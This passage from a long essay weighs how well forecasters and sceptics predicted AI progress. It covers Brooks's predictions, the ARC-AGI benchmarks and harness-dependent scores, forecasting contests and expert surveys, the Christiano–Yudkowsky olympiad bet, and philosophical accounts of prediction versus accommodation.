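The roboticist Rodney Brooks also doubts that superintelligence is near. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his view that people confuse real advances in one aspect of AI with the enormous task of building a "sentient volitional intelligence". On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, which he has reviewed every January since. For each, he gave the earliest year it could happen, the latest year, or both. He marked some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

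Brooks expected no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understood its own existence, or understood people as a six-year-old does, before 2050. If he is right, superintelligence is probably at least that far away too, because a machine that could outwit every government would presumably have to understand people better than a six-year-old does. But he did not say how to check whether a machine has such an understanding. Language models can already answer many questions about what people believe and want, and someone who shares his outlook could still say that the models do not really understand their answers.

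Two of Brooks's other predictions are easier to judge. He said that no laboratory would demonstrate a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and avoided repetitive patterns before 2023, or deploy one before 2025. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was not repetitive in the way older chatbots were, but it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next, so Brooks was roughly right about the timing.

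He also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning". In January 2024 he judged that large language models were that next big thing and had arrived on schedule. He had rightly said that it would be something researchers had already published papers about. But large language models are deep learning, so the result arguably counts against his expectation that progress would have to come from outside it.

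### A test set in advance

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought deep learning lacked this ability, and published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a machine cannot do well by memorising answers. People need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry to solve them.

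Scaling alone barely raised scores. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, although he didn't think o3 was AGI.

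Version 2, from 2025, required solvers to combine several rules or work out what a symbol stood for, and leading models at first scored only a few per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, argued that AI reasoning was still limited to areas that the training data covered well. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that by 24 July 2026 the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on version 1 and 90.4 per cent on version 2.

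Version 3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and make a plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many moves a machine takes compared with a person. The reference was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and the score for a level is

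(human moves / machine moves)²,

with a maximum of 1. A machine that needs 100 moves where the person needed 10 therefore gets 1 per cent, not 10. This makes trying everything a bad strategy. It also means that a low score does not show how many games a machine finished.

People had solved all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best score by a leading model at the launch was 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Later that spring GPT-5.5 reached 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent.

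### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The conditions are the same for every company's models, so this harness allows a fairer comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so they fit in the model's input. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness.

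TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. That comparison greatly exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing the conversation greatly raised its score.

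The higher score is still legitimate by Chollet's rule. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, and with good reason, since Opus 4.6 once used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game but 0 on an unfamiliar one. But he accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves also seems reasonable, because human players do not forget their thoughts after every turn.

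ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once machines could finish the games. The sceptics' own test, scored by their own method, refuted this prediction within six months. Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness at its highest reasoning effort, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize concludes that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI.

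Astra learned unfamiliar games from very little experience, which is evidence against a barrier that would keep machines below human level. It is much weaker evidence that machines can go far beyond people. ARC Prize's comparison group was about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and any score above the human reference counts as a tie.

### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

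Every time a machine passes a test, some sceptics say that the test never mattered. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 applies Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes to this habit. Sometimes a machine's success shows people a requirement they had not stated. For example, students discussing friendship with chatbots realised that they expect online friends to meet them when they are in the same town. But a critic who discovers such a requirement should be able to turn it into a new test. On this view, ARC-AGI is a progressive programme because each version identifies in advance what machines still cannot do. A critic who only adds reasons why the last success doesn't count is pursuing a degenerating programme.

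The judgement about ARC-AGI seems right, even after Astra's success. But the claim that some task is still easy for people and hard for machines has the same weakness as the feasibility premise, because no number of solved tasks can strictly refute it. Chollet has at least said he would give up this claim when nobody can make up such tasks any more, which is when he thinks AGI will have arrived.

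Some sceptics argue that the successful systems are not really language models. In 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they do better when they can write and run code, which manipulates symbols according to rules. Chollet said that o3 was not just a bigger GPT and suggested that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as he had long recommended.

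The sceptics have a reasonable case. Unlike GPT-3, the systems that succeeded were trained on problems with checkable answers and often used tools. Marcus had asked for symbols and Chollet for search well before those systems existed, so neither made up an excuse afterwards. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that larger versions of GPT-3 would be enough, with no further kind of training, was also wrong.

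The sceptics expected researchers to build what language models lacked, but the networks learned much of it. Training a model to reason adjusts the same parameters as training it to predict text. In the Standard harness, Astra invented its own compact notation for recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves to make next. It was manipulating symbols, as Marcus said an intelligent machine must, but its developers had not written a symbolic reasoner for it.

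Saying that Astra is not a language model would not help an opponent of the feasibility premise. If it isn't one, language models may still be unable to learn new games efficiently, but people have built a machine that can.

Chollet once said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years", partly because language models drew attention away from other ideas (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can check what those ideas would have produced, but his remark is harder to defend now that an OpenAI model has scored nearly full marks on his own test.

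### Aaronson on being wrong

In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he was wrong not to take more seriously the chance that AI would start to transform civilisation within the next decade. He changed his mind when he saw the evidence, around the time of the pandemic, and says he did not invent reasons why the progress didn't count. He later took a temporary position at OpenAI to work on safety.

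Aaronson partly defends his failure to foresee this progress. Yudkowsky had not expected it to come from scaling neural networks either, and seemed to be waiting for somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Hardly anyone foresaw what happened after 2012. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle he could have used to predict it, because researchers still don't understand deep learning's success well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

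Some experts thought they had such a principle. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented on Aaronson's post that researchers in 2010 believed they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He now thinks they greatly overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. This is better evidence for the premise than Aaronson's change of mind, because researchers in Belkin's field had a specific reason to expect an obstacle that turned out not to exist.

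Aaronson concludes that he put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He had thought that saying "it might take thousands of years" expressed great uncertainty, but in practice he was assuming that everything would stay much the same. He compares this to how most people treated COVID in early 2020. His lesson applies to anyone who now says that machines will stop near the human level because nobody has proved that they can go further. The lesson does not show that they will go further, and Aaronson said in the same post that he did not know whether his colleagues were right to expect language models to plateau soon.

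## Forecasts with dates and probabilities, and how they came out

A forecaster who gives a result a 5 per cent chance by a fixed date has much less room to reinterpret her words than someone who says "it might take thousands of years". Since 2021 many people have made such forecasts about AI, some for money, and enough of the dates have passed to score them. A single surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. It is more useful to compare forecasters who answered the same question, or to check whether their errors over many questions are mostly in the same direction.

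### Test scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score by any AI system on four tests on 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. One of the tests was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best system at the time got 6.9 per cent of them right, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual figure was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, another of the tests, they expected 57.1 per cent and the best system got about 68. The forecasters had also given probabilities for other scores, and they had considered both results very unlikely.

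Google published the record result on MATH, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic rather than too pessimistic.

But the forecasters' longer-range predictions were too low whatever the deadline. They had expected a score of just over 50 per cent in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but that score was reached three years early. He had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, which gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent by 2026.

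The results on the other two tests were less surprising. Programs improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, though few had recorded any predictions. When his group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

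Forecasts improved after this surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own for June 2023. The record on MATH that June was 69.6 per cent, and he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked himself level with the Metaculus crowd and put Hypermind's forecasters last, because the MMLU result was again far outside the range they expected. He was grading his own work, but he had published his reasons with his numbers. He had correctly expected larger models to improve the scores, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data.

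### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and they tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers published the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. One of these questions was about QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

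| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4 on each question. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this would be right only if the questions were independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have been wrong on all four, so the true ratio is much smaller, though still larger than the ratio from any one question.

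The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were lower still. Minerva had just scored 50 per cent, yet they gave only a 5 per cent chance of a score above 55 per cent in 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. Steinhardt thinks they overlooked Minerva's result, perhaps because they ran out of time.

The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

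Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of human extinction. The tournament therefore doesn't prove that people who worry about AI are better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

### Why 16 per cent beats 8 per cent by only two to one

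Christiano and Yudkowsky both worry about AI, but they disagree about whether it will improve steadily or in sudden leaps. In a September 2021 discussion, they and Cotra tried to work out what each view implied for the near future. Christiano expected AI to develop like aeroplanes or solar panels, with many modest improvements as an industry grew. Yudkowsky expected AI to be different from earlier technologies, and Christiano pressed him to name a difference that would be visible before the end of the world.

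That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a forecast they disagreed on, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. School students at the Olympiad try to solve six very hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and about 8 per cent of them win gold. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the chance of an AI doing so at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more.

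In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took two to three days. A year later, a version of DeepMind's Gemini read the problems in English and solved five of the six within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked its answers and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems. OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the olympiad (*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, 2025).

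Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought a gold unlikely. On his own figures, there was an 84 per cent chance that it would not happen. To see how far the result favours him over Christiano, divide the probabilities they gave to it:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this subject, which means moving from 50 per cent each to about 67 and 33. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have favoured Christiano by

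0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1,

which would have moved the reader only to about 52 and 48. Christiano expressed these stakes in bits, where one bit is a doubling. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

Only the ratio between the two forecasts matters. Yudkowsky gained as much over Christiano as a forecaster who says 90 per cent would gain over one who says 45. If Yudkowsky had said 80 per cent, he would have won by ten to one with a gold and lost by 4.6 to one without it. One commenter on the bet put the chance at 30 per cent, which beat Yudkowsky's forecast by almost two to one. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than Yudkowsky's 16 per cent. So even a clear win over Christiano does not show that Yudkowsky foresaw the result better than the field did.

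Even a ratio of two to one may be too high. Christiano first suggested that readers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky won the bet, but he stopped offering this as a rule after a commenter objected that neither man had thought carefully about the olympiad. The bet also had little to do with their main disagreement. Both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and Christiano said there was hardly any trend to extrapolate in this area because few people had invested in it.

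The result also depended on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither company's model solved it that July, but Yudkowsky had given no probability for that question, so the two forecasters can't be compared on it.

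Christiano had also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, again doubling the odds, from 1:3 to about 2:3. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His concern had become much more immediate by September 2026, when he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

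### What researchers say about dates

Surveys collect forecasts from many more people, but mostly about events that have not happened yet. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a short questionnaire that four groups of experts answered in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was an even chance of such a machine between about 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years.

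A later series of surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators, sets a much higher standard. It asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from 2016 and again went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences, so the answers from those years are easy to compare. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, then surveyed 2,778 researchers from a wider set of venues. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers in each round expected even odds:

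| Year of survey | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved twelve years closer in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. Most researchers evidently did not foresee the progress and changed their forecasts once they had seen it. That was sensible, but the revised dates cannot count as predictions of that progress.

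The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the 2024 survey, the date for even odds that machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. These answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

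Only about 10 per cent of the people invited to the survey replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the survey team removed those invited by mistake. The team thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the relevant conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, because such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

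### Cotra's biological comparisons

The surveys mostly record the opinions of people who do not specialise in AI risk. Several people who worry about AI risk have published their own dated forecasts, with more of their reasoning than the surveys include.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. Moravec had compared the brain with the hardware needed to run a mind, but Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one, using several biological comparisons to get a range. One of the smallest estimates was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10²⁴ operations. This assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 30 years. The largest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, was for the whole evolution of the brain.

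She then estimated how quickly hardware would get cheaper, how quickly methods would improve and how much developers would be willing to spend. She used these estimates to work out when someone could afford each amount of computation. Weighing the comparisons together, she arrived at a 50% chance by about 2050. In August 2022 she moved this date to about 2040.

Neither date has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast itself yet. The range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is so wide that the date depends heavily on how much weight she gave each comparison. Her method also could not have shown that transformative AI is impossible, because it assumes that some amount of training would produce it.

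### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely right and lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

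Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, is not neutral, because he was introducing a new scenario he had worked on with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's 2021 story also gave no probabilities for most of its events, so readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for it. But he correctly predicted the route and much of what followed, when professional forecasters were predicting a score of 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark.

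The new scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked its 2025 predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

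Progress fell furthest short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI's speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors now think they overestimated the initial speed-up. A controlled trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

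The overall figure of 65 per cent is the average of the averages for each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 per cent, but seven of them are about computing power, and the forecasters did not want those to dominate. Progress on METR's time horizons was slightly faster than in a central version of their forecasting model, but only 66 per cent as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

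If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. An adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By this estimate, the scenario's dates were too early by only a year or two.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the series' main predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind.

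### Forecasts for the end of 2025

By 2025 forecasters no longer underestimated test scores as badly as they had in 2021. A survey that began around the end of 2024 asked people to predict what the best scores would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
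| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, but they correctly expected large gains on all five. Their task was somewhat easier because OpenAI's o3 soon raised the score on FrontierMath to 24 per cent and the score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 per cent.

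The forecasters did worse on matters outside the tests. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they expected AI to become more prominent in public debate than it did. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* came closer on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion several months later than *AI 2027* predicted. Forecasts of AI's economic effects therefore erred in both directions, since forecasters expected too little revenue and *AI 2027* expected AI to speed up research more than it did.

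### A panel that expects a long wait

Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

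Part of the difference comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The two surveys also drew on different people. Respondents to the 2025 survey were close on test scores, but only over a single year, which is little evidence for whether 2030 is a better guess than 2050. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

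### When and whether

Most forecasts of human-level AI combine a belief about whether people will ever build it with a belief about when:

P(by year *t*) = P(ever) × P(by year *t* | ever).

Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure that people will eventually build superintelligence, and thinks that if they do, there is a 50 per cent chance it will be by 2060. Her forecast for 2060 is then 40 per cent. If she later raises it to 60 per cent, she may have kept her 80 per cent and become more confident about the date (0.8 × 0.75), or become certain that people will build it and only slightly more confident about the date (1 × 0.6). A reader who sees only the two forecasts cannot tell which happened.

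The dates from the AI Impacts surveys don't show this distinction, because the researchers combined the answers by fitting each person's estimates with a curve that eventually reaches 100 per cent. Doubt about whether it can be done therefore appears only as a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is more informative because it separates the two beliefs. Its panel's figures imply an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 and roughly half that, 40 per cent, by 2050. The remaining 20 per cent covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

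The olympiad bet tests the feasibility premise even less directly. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accepted the premise, so the gold medal could not decide between their views of it. The medal supports the premise only against someone who thought a gold less likely because they doubted that machines could reach broad human ability. We cannot tell from the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent who had this doubt, since someone who gave that answer may have thought that machines would win gold in 2035.

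Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, which is evidence for later dates but doesn't show that the premise is false. Still, a proponent who counts the faster-than-expected progress on MATH in the premise's favour, because faster progress makes hidden obstacles less likely, should also count slower-than-expected progress slightly against it.

A small survey by Cybernews in October 2026 asked researchers separately whether AGI could be built and how. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4 per cent of the 103 respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough. Four people, or 3.9 per cent, said nobody could build it.

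## How much support the progress gives on different accounts of evidence

The olympiad bet and the forecasting contests rewarded people for naming an outcome before it happened. Philosophers still disagree about whether evidence is stronger when someone predicted it. Their answers affect how much credit early proponents of the feasibility premise can claim for having held it before GPT-3. Most philosophers who think prediction matters give a further reason why it does, such as what a successful prediction shows about the predictor's method. Each reason raises a different question about language models.

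### The date by itself

Mill had a low opinion of successful predictions, which he called "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The economist John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921 and tried to explain why other people don't. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before the results come in usually has some other reason to believe it, while someone who makes one up to fit the results may have no reason except the fit. Keynes thought the early hypothesis is often better supported because of that other reason, and that a mere guess gains nothing from having come first.

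The philosopher Colin Howson made this argument more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* give his example of Mercury's orbit, which compares general relativity with a version of Newton's theory in which the sun is slightly flattened, by exactly the amount needed to explain Mercury's motion. This version cannot be more probable than Newton's theory alone, because it asserts everything in that theory and adds a claim about the sun. If relativity and Newton's theory start out equally probable, the adjusted version starts out less probable than relativity. Relativity and the adjusted version both explain Mercury's orbit, so the orbit does not reduce relativity's advantage.

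On this view, language models support the premise as much for a student who first heard of it in 2026 as for I. J. Good, who defended it in 1965. Good had other reasons for believing it, such as the example of the human brain, but the student can use those reasons too. It makes no difference to a proponent's or a critic's case whether someone made the right prediction in an old blog post.

Howson's point also applies to detailed forecasts. The claim that people will reach superintelligence by scaling neural networks cannot be more probable than the premise that superintelligence can be built, because it includes that premise and adds a method. It may sound more convincing, though, because it matches much more of what has happened since 2020.

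### Coin tosses and reliable methods

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argued that evidence can give a hypothesis more support when it was predicted than when it was already known. In his example, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, reports the results, and predicts heads on the 100th. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first, gets the first 99 right, and also has heads for the 100th. Both assert the same sequence, and the same 99 results agree with it. But people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the 100th toss at about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

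Their answers make sense because a guesser would get 99 tosses right with probability

(1/2)⁹⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

Even someone who had thought the chance that this person could foresee coin tosses was one in a trillion should now be almost certain of it. The success is evidence that the method is reliable, which makes its next prediction more credible.

Maher thinks chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev published a table of 62 known elements and described three more that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical of such patterns. After gallium and scandium were discovered and matched two of his descriptions, chemists came to expect the third element, and the Royal Society gave him a medal before anyone had found it. The number of known elements that fitted his pattern had risen only from 62 to 64, so Maher thinks the predictions themselves changed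 chemists' minds. Douglas and Magnus are less sure, because the table also organised many known facts. They add that some of Mendeleev's predictions were wrong.

The philosopher Roger White compares a theorist's reliability with an archer's aim. A theory's fit with a fact is some evidence that the theorist's way of arriving at theories tends to lead her to the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit that fact. White thinks this matters even to well-informed scientists, because nobody can fully see how reliable their own ways of weighing evidence are.

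The early proponents did not design the premise to fit language models, so by White's rule the models could be evidence that the proponents had good aim. But Maher's predictor had to predict every toss, whereas the premise commits its holders to very little, so their more specific predictions are a better test. Events have more or less settled four of the predictions Yudkowsky made between 2008 and 2013. He was right about Cyc and about the breadth of AI abilities, but wrong so far about smooth progress and hardware.

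For illustration, suppose that a reliable way of judging AI gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time, while guessing gets them right half the time. The chance of getting those two right and the other two wrong is

0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 0.026

with the reliable method, and

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063

by guessing. A reader who gave even odds that Yudkowsky's method was reliable should now give it about 29 per cent. The four questions were not equally hard, so the exact figure means little, but a mixed record like this is a reason to trust his method less.

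Yudkowsky's mistakes about hardware should make people less confident in the premise if they accept it because he does. But people can also examine the main reasons for it themselves, including that the brain is a physical object and that evolution produced it without foresight. His mistakes don't weaken those reasons. The same applies to sceptics such as LeCun. His mistake about the table is a reason to rely less on his judgement of what text can teach a machine, but it doesn't refute his arguments for learning from video.

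Moravec and Legg predicted the route better, so Maher's reasoning favours them. But Douglas and Magnus describe the philosopher Eric Barnes's objection that if enough people are guessing coin tosses, a successful guesser looks more like a lottery winner than an expert. So many people have made forecasts about AI that a few good records were likely by chance. Moravec and Legg are more impressive than lucky guessers because they explained their reasoning, and the growth of computing power turned out to matter for roughly the reasons they gave.

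The philosopher Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. In that case, it hardly matters whether someone predicted the first 99 tosses or watched them, because anybody can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concluded that the important question is whether the parts of a claim are connected, so that the success of one part is a reason to expect the rest. For example, a claim that the sun contains helium and that 17 is a prime number has two parts with no such connection.

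The premise also has two parts, since a superintelligence must match people and then go far beyond them. Success at the first part is evidence for the second only if the methods that bring machines to the human level keep working above it. The result of Lange's test therefore depends on whether there is a ceiling near the human level, which is disputed.

### The route as an adjustable number

The philosopher John Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), he argues that Maher's account is best seen as a less well formulated version of his own. He starts from the premise that people can make almost any central idea fit the facts by adding assumptions. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's complaint that if fitting the facts were enough, evidence could never favour one central idea over another.

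Worrall therefore asks what the evidence was needed for. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can shine light from a sodium lamp through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from it. The measurements are then good evidence that sodium light is a wave of this length, but only for someone who has other reasons to think that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional support. The physicist can then use the wavelength to predict the pattern that a single slit will produce. If the prediction is right, the result supports the whole theory, including the claim that light is a wave.

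Worrall contrasts two cases of adjusting a theory to fit the facts. Some creationists who date the world to 4004 BC have explained fossils by supposing, as the naturalist Philip Gosse did, that God made the rocks with the fossils already inside. For someone who already believes in this creation, the fossils are an excellent reason to accept Gosse's version, but they are no reason to believe in the creation itself. The astronomers who explained the path of Uranus by assuming an unknown planet had also fitted their theory to the facts, but they could then predict where to find Neptune.

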